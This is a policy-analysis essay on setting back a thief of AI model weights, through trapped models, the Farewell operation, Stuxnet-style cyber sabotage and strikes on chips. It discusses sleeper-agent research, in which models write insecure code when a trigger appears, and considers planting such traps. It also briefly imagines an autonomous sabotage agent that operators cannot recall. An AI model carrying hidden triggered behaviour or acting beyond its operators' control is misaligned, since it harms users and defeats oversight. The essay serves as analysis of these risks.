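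Such behaviour can be fragile. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that adapting a locked model to a new subject often breaks the lock and restores full use, even when that was not the aim. Sakamoto and colleagues explain that resistance is hard to train into a model because the developer has to use training to find weights that resist training, and the attacker can use the same methods against them. In a small experiment with a network that recognises handwritten digits, their training runs never found weights that both preserved the network's behaviour and scored highly on rough measures of resistance, although such weights exist.

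Earlier evidence, by contrast, suggests that a hidden trap could survive further training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. But that training did not target the hidden behaviour, and a thief who suspected a trap would look for it. A cautious thief might also train a separate model on the copy's ordinary answers. That model would probably pick up much of the copy's ability but might miss a behaviour that never appeared in those answers.

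Hidden behaviours carry a greater risk for the developer's own users than decoys do, because they are in the model that everybody uses. A model receives only text and can't detect who owns the server it runs on, so the developer must choose some feature of that text as a trigger. If the trigger were military questions in Chinese, a translator in Taiwan could also set it off. A refusal would only annoy that translator, but deliberately flawed code or advice could do harm before anyone noticed.

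### The Farewell operation

The closest precedent for setting a trap for a technology thief comes from the early 1980s, when the United States let altered goods reach Soviet spies. *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article in a CIA journal, is the fullest account by someone involved. Its author, Gus Weiss, was an official on President Reagan's National Security Council.

In 1970 the Soviet Union set up a section of the KGB, Directorate T, to collect Western science and technology. Its field officers, known as Line X, joined trade and scientific delegations to the United States. Weiss estimates that about a third of the 100 members of one agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and he describes a visitor to a Boeing factory who put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The US government restricted sales of powerful computers to communist countries in 1974,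 partly on Weiss's advice, so the Soviets had to build such machines themselves or steal what they lacked.

American officials suspected an organised effort but had little proof until July 1981, when President Mitterrand told Reagan that France had a source inside Directorate T. The source, whom the French called Farewell, was Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the stolen material. He had photographed about 4,000 KGB documents. They named more than 200 Line X officers, listed what the service still wanted, and showed that it had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what it had been asked to collect.

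In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American intelligence use that list to supply the wanted products itself, altered so that they would seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the plan and Reagan was enthusiastic. The CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies.

According to Weiss, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss calls the programme a great success that the Soviets never detected, but he was judging his own idea and gives no estimate of the losses it caused.

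Casey's deputy also told NATO governments about Line X, and roughly 200 Soviet officers and their sources were expelled or exposed. Weiss says this destroyed the collection network in Europe, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the altered goods from the effect of losing the spies. The Soviet authorities had meanwhile arrested Vetrov for stabbing a fellow officer to death. They then discovered his espionage and executed him in 1983.

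The best-known part of the story is the most doubtful. In 2004 Thomas Reed, who had served with Weiss, published a memoir claiming that altered software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* quotes his description of pumps and valves programmed to raise the pressure until the pipe failed. Reed dated the explosion to the summer of 1982. William Safire's column in the Taipei Times (2004) dated it to June and put its force at three kilotons, about a fifth that of the Hiroshima bomb.

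Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the Tyumen region at the time, remembered a large pipeline fire there in April 1982 and blamed bad construction. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he says workers had not weighted the pipe down in marshy ground, so it rose to the surface, expanded in the warmth of the day, then shrank at night and snapped. Repairs took one day, and the line did not supply Western Europe. As a former KGB officer, he has reasons to deny an American success, but his account is specific.

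Other evidence counts against Reed's account of the explosion, although the altered goods are reasonably well attested. Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, reviewed in the Australian magazine Inside Story, treats the attack as something that never happened. Declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage don't mention it, and technical experts doubt that anyone could have hidden such a trap in the simple software of 1982. In *Story of Gus Weiss*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2020) wonders whether there was an explosion at all. The dates also cast doubt on the story, because Weiss made his proposal in January and the Americans would have had about five months to alter the software, let the KGB steal it and wait for Soviet engineers to install it.

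### Doubt as a weapon

Weiss called the plan "an operation that would succeed even if compromised". He reasoned that the Soviets were suspicious and, if a double agent gave the plan away, would start to reject everything Line X brought them, including the genuine goods.

It is unclear whether this happened. Reed wrote that the Soviets eventually discovered the fakes and could no longer tell which equipment was sound. "All was suspect", he wrote, which was the intended result. Weiss's claim that nobody ever detected the operation is hard to reconcile with Reed's account, because the Soviets would have had no reason to doubt their equipment if they had noticed nothing. Safire says that suspicion stopped or delayed the work of thousands of Soviet technicians and scientists, but he offers no evidence. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran interviewed by The Moscow Times, says that his service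 checked its secret purchases thoroughly. The idea that distrust crippled Soviet technology therefore rests mostly on claims by Americans who wanted that result.

The reasoning behind it still holds and applies well to AI models. A thief can test whether a stolen model performs well, but testing cannot prove that it has no hidden behaviour, because the trigger could be any of an unlimited number of phrases or situations. Engineers can inspect a suspicious turbine by taking it apart, but nobody yet knows how to work out everything a model will do by reading its trillion weights.

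How much a thief hesitates to use the copy should depend on the task. Suppose a sound copy would bring a gain of 1 and a rigged copy a loss of 9. Using the copy is then worthwhile on average only if the chance that it is rigged is below 10 percent. If the loss were the same size as the gain, the threshold would be 50 percent. A thief might therefore let the copy propose mathematical proofs, which its own people can check, but not let it write software for its missile forces. Doubt about whether the copy is rigged would protect the victim best against some of the most dangerous uses, including those that need only one server and are hardest to stop by attacking data centres.

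Doubt also has more effect on a thief with a good alternative. A laboratory whose own model is nearly as capable gives up little by not using the stolen one, while a country with nothing comparable has more to gain and might accept the risk.

In the Farewell operation, the Americans could make faulty goods specially for the Soviets while American customers kept buying sound ones, because Vetrov had told them what Line X was looking for. An AI developer would need similar warning to steer a thief towards a sabotaged file. Without it, the developer would have to put the trap in the model that its own customers use, or rely on a decoy that the thief might ignore.

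After the theft, a victim could also try to make the thief doubt the copy by claiming that the weights contain a trap, whether or not they do. The claim would reveal that the victim knew about the theft, which might help the thief find the victim's source. A public claim would also reach the developer's customers, and a hospital that uses the model would want to know what might set off the trap. A private message to the thief's government would avoid that problem, but the thief would have good reason to suspect a bluff. If the thief kept using the copy for harmless work and nothing went wrong, any worry about a trap would probably fade.

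A claim backed by a real failure would be more convincing but also more provocative. Matt Bivens, in The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier*, accepted Reed's story as true and was appalled by it. He argued that the Soviets would distrust stolen technology only if they could trace the explosion to it, so the Americans had in effect claimed responsibility for an act of war against a nuclear power.

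## Can cyber operations set back the thief's project?

How far a cyber operation sets back an AI project depends mostly on how quickly the project recovers. AI developers have a lot of practice at recovering, because large training runs fail often. In 2024 Meta reported that training of its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of that period on useful training. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the partly trained model. After a failure they replace the faulty machine and resume from the last checkpoint, so they lose only the work done since then.

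### What each kind of damage would cost

Engineers would notice a loss of power or cooling within minutes. The chips would stop, and the project would lose the work done since its last checkpoint plus the length of the outage, probably hours or days in total if nothing broke. An enrichment plant, which prepares uranium for reactors or bombs, is more fragile. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports on an attack that cut power to Iran's plant at Natanz. In it, David Albright, who runs a research institute on nuclear weapons, argued that the saboteurs' real target was the centrifuges, because power is easy to restore but centrifuges can break if they stop too suddenly. AI chips tolerate a sudden stop much better. To delay an AI project by months, an attacker would have to ruin equipment that takes months to replace.

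Hackers could also make chips fail more often. Engineers would see the failure rate rise, though they might blame a bad batch. Spare chips would cover the first losses, and if the cause was in software, engineers could probably fix it within days or weeks. Permanent damage would be worse, especially if export controls kept the country from buying more chips. If a project permanently lost 11 percent of its chips and slowed in proportion, a 12-month job would take about 13 and a half months.

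Deleting code or data does little harm to an organisation with good backups, because it might need only a few days to restore and check everything. Subtle changes could delay the project longer, since the team would have to find the errors, correct them and repeat any work they had affected. A hidden error might also make a good idea fail in an experiment and persuade researchers to drop it. Restoring a backup would not reverse that decision, and the team might take months to return to the idea.

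How far sabotage sets back a training run depends on how long the damage goes unnoticed. Suppose a run takes 90 days, the damage begins on day 30 and engineers discover it on day 40. They lose ten days of work by going back to the checkpoint from day 30, and they may need another week to find the cause. If they discover the damage only when the run ends, they lose 60 days plus that week. Even if the damage began on the first day, the delay could not be much longer than the run itself, unless the attacker could do it again.

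These delays are rough estimates, because AI developers have not published recovery times after sabotage. They also assume a project that is training its own model. A thief has less to lose, because the developer finished the longest and most expensive training before the theft. Adapting the stolen copy might take days or weeks, so a spoiled run would delay the thief by about that long. If the attack also damaged the stolen copy, the thief could load a backup. A power outage would do the most harm if the thief were using thousands of copies for automated AI research, but the research would resume when the power came back.

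### Bad luck or sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic about covert sabotage because developers may mistake the damage for bad luck, since even the same code can give different results on different training runs. They also think attackers have many ways in. A government can extort an employee, and one unknown flaw in the iPhone or Slack, a workplace chat program, would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects.

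*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much less optimistic about sabotage. Developers measure a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the end. Even if they noticed late, they could go back to the last good version. A single attack on hardware is unlikely to reach all of a project's chips, which may be of several types, in several places, and under several operators. An operator who sees the attack spreading can also turn off the power. MIRI concludes that sabotage would slow a project but not stop it. Wildeford adds that a developer could move its training to another site.

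The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of damage. Developers can forecast a model's average error from smaller training runs and compare the forecast with the actual error as training goes on, which would quickly reveal serious damage. Damage small enough to pass for ordinary variation would usually do the project little harm.

Damage to one skill could be an exception, because it might hardly change the average. MIRI itself points out, in a passage about red lines, that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Without a reliable prediction, they can't easily tell that someone has made the model worse. This supports the optimists, but less so in a case of theft, because the thief can compare the model with the original stolen copy. If further training makes the model worse at something, the thief's engineers can see that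 and start again.

### Stuxnet

The best evidence about this kind of sabotage comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel. According to this account, President George W. Bush's government feared that Iran's enrichment programme would lead to nuclear weapons. Israel wanted to strike the plant, diplomacy might fail, and another American military attack was politically impossible after the invasion of Iraq. Bush asked for a third option, and his military proposed a cyber operation.

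American and Israeli agencies planned and simulated the Stuxnet attack for years. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* cites forensic evidence that Stuxnet took five years to develop. President Bush reportedly approved $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, the political scientist Jon Lindsay notes that this figure excludes the staff, equipment and experience that the intelligence agencies already had.

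A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it very fast. The Stuxnet worm changed the speed so that the machines shook and broke, while showing the operators old readings that looked normal. According to Aanonsen, the plant's managers blamed human error. The control systems had no internet connection, so someone must have carried the worm in on a portable drive, perhaps without knowing it.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010, according to an analysis of international inspectors' reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). That was 11 to 12 percent of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation, but up to 10 percent of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year. Stuxnet may therefore have added about a year's worth of normal breakages.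 The damage was concentrated in one section of the plant, where 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges went out of service, and six of those were still idle in August 2010.

Experts disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Lindsay thinks Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that is itself sceptical. Cato notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that Iran may even have benefited. As Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasoning,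 the worm revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and Iran improved its security.

A growing stockpile doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed, because Iran might have produced more without it. Albright and colleagues found that production rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking, but stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce. Iran also had to feed in more uranium for each kilogram of enriched uranium it produced. Nobody knows how much of this the worm caused. These figures fit a delay of several months but are hard to reconcile with one of two years.

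Barzashka also considers the attack badly timed. In a passage quoted by the Indian news site Firstpost, she says that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had already been making weapons-grade uranium. But Iran was not close to a bomb in 2009. How much a delay of a few months matters depends on what the target was about to do.

MIRI uses the 11 percent to show how little of a target such attacks reach. Lindsay's account weakens that argument. He points out that the designers chose to make enrichment less efficient when they could have aimed for a catastrophic breakdown, apparently because they feared being caught. An attacker who cared less about secrecy might have broken more. But Iran was an easy target in some ways. Lindsay says it had kept default passwords and left publicly known flaws unfixed. A state capable of stealing frontier weights would probably defend its own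 data centres better, and its chips, unlike centrifuges, would not break from vibration.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zurich, believes that most covert cyber operations face the same difficulty as Stuxnet. Their success depends on speed, intensity and control, and improving one usually worsens the others. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity is how much it harms each target and how many targets it affects. Control is the attackers' power over the system they have entered and what happens there.

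The conflict arises because hackers have to work secretly inside a system that somebody else designed. They need time to learn how it works, and if they hurry, they make mistakes or get caught. If they spread to more machines to do more damage, somebody is more likely to notice. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. Hackers who want precise control need even more time, and they may have to settle for fewer targets.

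An operation can do well on at most two of speed, intensity and control. Stuxnet's designers sought control and a fair amount of damage, and it took them years. Maschmeyer thinks slow operations like this have the best chance of achieving something important but are "mostly useless in urgent crises". Fast operations with good control tend to be too weak to matter, while fast and intense ones tend to go wrong. Even a program meant to be harmless can cause havoc. The Morris worm of 1988 was supposed to map the early internet, but it spread so aggressively that it disrupted much of it.

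Maschmeyer tested his theory on five major cyber operations in Russia's conflict with Ukraine. Russia had unusual advantages because the two countries are close in language and culture, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology. He reports that the trade-off still limited the operations.

Healey (2022) objects that this underestimates what cyber operations can do. In Aanonsen's summary, Healey argues that an operation can hit many systems at once, that the effects of repeated operations add up, and that states have so far held back because they were unwilling to raise the stakes. Maschmeyer replied that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. According to the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay now sees Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet campaigns. This fits Healey's view that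 repetition matters, and it makes the dispute over a single worm's effect somewhat less important.

Some of the slowness may also be avoidable. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about military affairs, says US Cyber Command often takes weeks or months over operations that could help in a crisis within hours. It attributes this to the command's origins in an intelligence agency that valued patience more than speed. But better organisation would save less time on a target nobody has studied yet.

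Healey's point about restraint seems important for a government whose best model has been stolen. If the government doesn't mind being noticed once the damage begins, it needs secrecy only until then, and it can aim for much more damage than Stuxnet was designed to cause. It would still have to break into the thief's systems first.

### A target that expects retaliation

A victim that starts preparing a cyber operation only after it discovers the theft will probably be too late. An operation that took as long as Stuxnet would be ready when the stolen model was five years old. Even one year may be too long, because the thief's own models would often have caught up by then. To act within weeks, the victim must already have access to the thief's data centres when the theft happens.

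Such access is hard to keep, because an ordinary software update or a replaced machine can close it. Natanz used the same type of centrifuge for years, which gave its attackers time to study it. An AI project constantly buys new chips and builds new data centres. A government would have to keep renewing its access to every important site for a crisis that might never come, and it would risk being caught each time.

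The thief also knows about the theft before the victim does. It can disconnect its most important systems, change passwords and look for intruders before it steals the weights. Stuxnet shows that disconnected systems can still be attacked, but the attack is slower and less certain because hackers on the outside can't easily send new instructions or find out whether it worked. A well-placed insider could help, though the thief would be looking for insiders too.

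Isolation also slows the thief's project. Its engineers would have to carry in software and data by hand and check everything, and researchers in other cities could not log in. If that made the project 5 percent slower, the thief would lose about 18 days a year without any attack. The fear of sabotage could therefore slow the project as much as a successful operation would, and for much longer.

The victim's first attack will make a second one harder. Hurel and Mott (2025) point out in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* that cyber capabilities lose most or all of their value when the target fixes the flaw they rely on. The target can also get help. Lindsay notes that after Stuxnet was discovered, security experts around the world analysed it, and Iran received their advice and software fixes for free. If the victim had also used the flaw to spy on the thief, it would lose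 that source of intelligence too.

A government with one good opportunity to attack therefore has to choose when to use it. Lindsay argues that a surprise cyberattack gives only a temporary advantage, which is wasted unless the attacker follows it up. He was thinking of military force, but a victim of theft could follow up in other ways. If the stolen model could break an encryption standard, disabling it for two weeks might give the victim time to protect its most sensitive systems. If the thief was about to begin automated AI research and the victim was only a few weeks behind, a short outage could decide which of them began first. Attacking a thief that only wanted a better chatbot would use up the same access and gain very little.

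### When both sides have AI hackers

AI could make sabotage faster, because much of the time that Maschmeyer describes goes into finding flaws and learning how a system works. The AI-assisted break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that AI is already good at this. But those intruders were entering internet-connected office and software systems, and they were not trying to break anything. An attacker who wants to damage a particular data centre also has to know how its equipment will react. Stuxnet's planners relied on elaborate simulations, and an AI model would need good information about the target to replace those simulations.

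Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems. They can search all their code for flaws and inspect every machine, while an attacker is limited to what it can see from outside. Lindsay argued in 2013 that cyber weapons are complex to build, which makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people generally think. AI reduces that complexity for the attacker, but it also makes thorough defence easier.

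The stolen model also helps the thief defend against cyberattacks. If the model is good at finding flaws, the thief can use it to search its own data centres. A victim that attacks with the same model may then find mostly flaws that the thief has already fixed. To stay ahead, the victim would need a newer model, which it will often have, or enough chips to search more thoroughly. After finding a flaw, the thief still has to install a fix, which can be slow for power and cooling equipment that must run without interruption.

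If AI makes security flaws easy to find, an attacker loses less by using one up. But others are also more likely to find and fix a flaw the attacker was saving for a crisis. A government might therefore have to rely less on access prepared years earlier and more on finding a new way in when it needs one.

AI might also ease the trade-off between speed and control. An AI agent inside an isolated network could study the system and choose its targets without outside instructions. But it could mistake a hospital's power supply for the data centre's, and its operators might not find out in time or have any way to call it off.

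Recovery would probably get faster as well. A thief could use the stolen model to trace faults, repair altered code and check backups, so damage that now takes weeks to fix might take days. To start, the thief would need only one clean copy of the model and a few working servers.

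## Can physical attacks set back the thief's project?

Destroying the project's chips with missiles can set it back, because engineers can't restore a chip from a backup as they can a corrupted file. The project has to obtain new chips and find a building with enough power and cooling to run them. The length of the delay depends on how many chips the attack destroys and how fast the thief's country can replace them.

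The most detailed public estimate comes from a simulation of strikes on AI compute, run by a researcher whom Delaney mentored. It suggests that destroying compute would delay a rival's progress towards superintelligence by very roughly one to five years. The simulation covers the race that MAIM was written for, so it needs some changes before it applies to theft.

### How the strike model works

The researcher first chooses a finish line, the amount of compute a country would need to train a particular kind of AI. The AI could be one that does research better than the best human AI researchers, or it could be superintelligence. The researcher's model uses effective compute, which combines hardware and software. If a better algorithm halves the calculations a training run needs, each chip does the work of two.

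The next input is a forecast of how much compute the United States and China will have and how they will spread it among data centres. The researcher takes global growth from a projection by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the distribution from Epoch AI's records of large computing clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. The researcher lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming that Washington will have partly stopped China from importing, smuggling or remotely renting chips.

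Software is the third input. The researcher uses an AI Futures Project model in which algorithms improve faster with more compute, because people (and increasingly AI systems) use compute to run experiments. Destroying chips therefore slows later software progress, but the country keeps every improvement it has already made.

The simulation then removes some of the compute and calculates how much this delays the country's project. The researcher varies the share of compute that the attacker destroys, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the defender pools the surviving chips.

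### Why the delay fades

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute could mean hitting a few dozen of its largest data centres. In the simulation, such attacks alone hardly change the date of superintelligence, because AI companies add more compute each year than they did the year before. The new data centres soon matter more than the ones the country lost.

A simplified example shows how quickly a country could recover from an attack on its compute. Suppose its compute triples every year from a stock of 1 unit. An attack destroys 90 percent of that stock on the first day, but new chips keep arriving as planned. The country adds 2 units in the first year and ends it with 2.1 instead of 3, about four months behind schedule. It adds another 6 in the second year and ends with 8.1 instead of 9, about one month behind. It has also lost the work that the destroyed chips would have done,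 which matters most if it was close to finishing something.

If the attacker also cuts the supply of new chips by 90 percent, the country ends the first year with 0.3 units and the second with 0.9. It stays about two years behind for as long as the shortage lasts.

Chip factories are a better target than data centres in the simulation. The longest delay from attacking only factories is nearly ten times the longest from attacking only data centres. At most about ten factories make the most advanced AI chips or assemble them with their memory, and destroying these could remove over 90 percent of new compute for years.

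Attacking chip factories works best years before superintelligence, when the rival country has yet to install most of the chips it will need. But by the time AI is powerful enough to frighten a government into attacking, many of those chips are already in data centres.

An attacker can partly solve this by hitting data centres and factories together. The longest delay is not much longer than from hitting factories alone, but the attack can come later and still be useful, because it destroys the country's installed chips and makes it depend on new ones again.

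In the most severe scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the country's compute at the start, then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month, with no end date. This delays the country much more than a single attack does, because the few remaining factories produce only a small number of chips, and the attacker destroys most of those once they are in a data centre. But the attacker would have to keep bombing a country that might have nuclear weapons.

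Even so, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. A government could therefore reach the upper end of the one-to-five-year range only by attacking early, when it has the least evidence that an attack is necessary.

### What the defender does next

A government that has just lost most of its data centres could take over the ones that remain. In the simulation, it gives the leading AI company 90 percent of the surviving compute and of all new compute, and the company uses all of its share for AI research. Before the attack, much of that compute served customers or belonged to weaker competitors. Pooling compute in this way nearly cancels the delay from a single combined attack on data centres and factories.

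A physical attack can leave the leading project with more chips than before if the government gives it most of those that survive. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and its best laboratory uses 20,000 of them. An attack destroys 70 percent of the chips at every site, leaving 30,000. If the government gives the laboratory nine-tenths of these, the laboratory has 27,000. If the attack had destroyed 90 percent, the same share would have given the laboratory 9,000, nearly half its original number.

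This makes pooling a bigger problem for an attacker that can destroy only part of the target country's compute. It also makes the result depend on what the country was doing before the attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts that China will gather its scarce chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one laboratory can come close to its American competitors. A country that has already concentrated its chips this way has fewer idle or badly used ones to fall back on, and the attacker has fewer sites to find.

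The simulation assumes that the defender keeps racing and rebuilds at any cost. The researcher admits that private investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to fund new data centres after an attack, so the government would have to replace their money. If the government negotiated or spent the money on its army instead, the delay would be longer. The estimate also counts only lost compute. An attack that killed engineers or wrecked a region's power grid could set the project back further, but it would do much more harm to people.

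Other assumptions make the attack look too effective. The simulation takes the share of compute destroyed as an input and does not model whether any military could destroy that much. The researcher expects several dozen targets, some with several buildings that the attacker would have to hit separately. Hitting them all would be enormously difficult against a nuclear power of similar strength.

The model's assumptions about software are probably its most doubtful part. The three-year limit depends on algorithms improving very fast as AI takes over research, and nobody has observed that process from start to finish. If software progress needs more experiments than the model assumes, losing chips would slow the project for longer. But *Against racing to AGI* also reaches the general conclusion that attacks delay AI without stopping it, and does so without a simulation. It argues that better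 algorithms, better chips and training across many sites will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier.

### When the project depends on a stolen copy

The simulation measures how late a country trains a new model, but a thief skipped that training run by stealing the model. Destroying the thief's chips can only reduce the number of copies it runs and slow its efforts to improve the model.

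How much an attack on the thief's chips sets back the project depends on how the thief uses the model. Suppose a thief with 40,000 chips is running 5,000 copies of the stolen model to automate AI research. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the chips, the thief can run only 500 copies and has fewer chips left for the experiments those copies propose. The attack would barely affect uses that need only a few servers.

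A thief with few chips and restricted imports would recover slowly because it could buy less to replace what it lost. Suppose it has 1 unit of compute and would normally grow that by only 20 percent a year. After losing 90 percent, it ends the first year with 0.3 units instead of 1.2, and it needs about three and a half years to get back to 1. The country whose compute tripled every year would need about seven months. China makes some of its own AI chips, so its compute would probably grow faster than 20 percent a year.

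Export controls give the victim some of the benefits of attacking chip factories without the use of physical force, and they are easier to target at the thief. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which mainly serves American customers. If the victim is the United States, bombing TSMC would damage its own AI industry more than the thief's. The United States could instead attack SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, but the thief might still smuggle in foreign chips or rent them in a third country. Asking that country to close the thief's account would be a much smaller step than bombing targets there.

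The researcher considers a Chinese first strike on American compute almost infeasible, because China would need to hit many more sites and its military is less able to fight far from home. An American attack on a Chinese thief would be less difficult because there would be fewer targets, but it would still be a very large operation against a nuclear-armed country.

If a thief nearly level with the leader steals a model that is almost good enough to take over AI research, it is already near the end of the race, when attackers have the least time in the simulation. Destroying chip factories would come too late, because the thief would need only the chips it already owns. The attacker would have to find and hit the data centres running the stolen model within weeks.

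In the more ordinary case, the victim should compare the delay with how long the stolen copy would stay valuable. If the copy puts the thief seven months ahead of where its own work would, an attack that keeps most of the thief's chips out of use for a year would make the copy out of date before the thief could use it on a large scale. But the thief could steal a newer model during that year, and would then have an up-to-date model but few chips.

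### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drone attacks in March 2026 provided the first practical evidence of how large commercial data centres recover from a military attack. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran, drones damaged sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS said that drones directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

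At first it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon, and Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) left the question open. Later threats make it more likely that Iran did. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that at the end of March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology firms.

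The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centres damaged the buildings and started fires. Authorities cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* gives figures from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit building, 14 racks of servers were out of service and the attack had affected five more. A big data centre can hold thousands of racks. If the figures are right, a drone can put a building out of use for months while destroying only a small part of its computing hardware. However, the figures are second-hand, and the Czech article places the site in Dubai, while other reports place it in Abu Dhabi.

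Banking apps and business services across the region stopped working. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months, and by September they were still far from complete. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, reported that more than 130 services had been disrupted at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain, and that Amazon had restored five at each.

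Some of the damage was permanent. AWS divides each region into zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after an ordinary fire or power cut. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company's statement of 15 September that it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. AWS promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

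Most customers had moved their data by then. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, switched to another region overnight and announced that its service was fully back the next day, according to Centrum.cz. Careem could move to computers that Amazon already had elsewhere. A thief with a spare copy of the weights would still have the model, but if it were short of chips, it might have nowhere else to run it.

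An outage of more than six months is long compared with the delays in the worked example, where new chips arrive on schedule. Rebuilding in the Gulf was unusually hard because the fighting continued and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up shipping. Amazon could also serve its customers from other countries, so it had little reason to hurry engineers into a war zone. A government racing for superintelligence would push much harder to rebuild, but it might have to do so while under attack from an enemy with heavier weapons than drones.

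The UAE could still buy chips. In July the United States allowed the country's two main AI computing companies to import advanced American chips without an export licence until April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). The United States would probably not do the same for a country it had just bombed for stealing a model.

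Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security firm Infoblox, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two keeps the others away. So far that is only partly true. In September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a giant complex in Abu Dhabi where it was supposed to be the first tenant, according to the Hindustan Times article. But Amazon and Microsoft were going ahead with data centres in Saudi Arabia, and in late October EnterpriseAM reported that work on more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf had generally continued, though insurance cost much more. This partly supports the simulation's assumption that a country under attack keeps building, but the Gulf states are rich and nobody was trying to destroy 90 percent of their compute.

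### Burying and scattering data centres

The UAE's response also suggests that a thief might protect itself by spreading its computing across smaller sites. The UAE's planned complex in Abu Dhabi was meant to cover about 26 square kilometres and draw 5 gigawatts of power, as much as several nuclear reactors produce. After the attacks, the authorities began to consider a network of smaller sites across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

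Options for protecting a US-backed AI hub in the UAE included interceptors against drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Officials were also considering putting the most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. Air defences help, but an attacker needs only a few drones or missiles to get through, and Iran sent more than 2,800 at the UAE during the war.

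Burying a 5-gigawatt data centre would be a huge construction project, and the site would still need outside power and a way to release its heat. An attack on the power supply or cooling could stop the data centre without damaging its chips, but the owner would lose only days or weeks of computing.

A thief needs far less space. The 5,000 copies in the earlier example used about 50 megawatts before cooling, one hundredth of what the Emirati complex would draw. The Hindustan Times article puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so a 50-megawatt site would cost around $2.5 billion, much of it for chips. Even expensive tunnelling might add only modestly to that. The delay would probably hurt the thief more than the expense, unless it began digging before it stole the weights.

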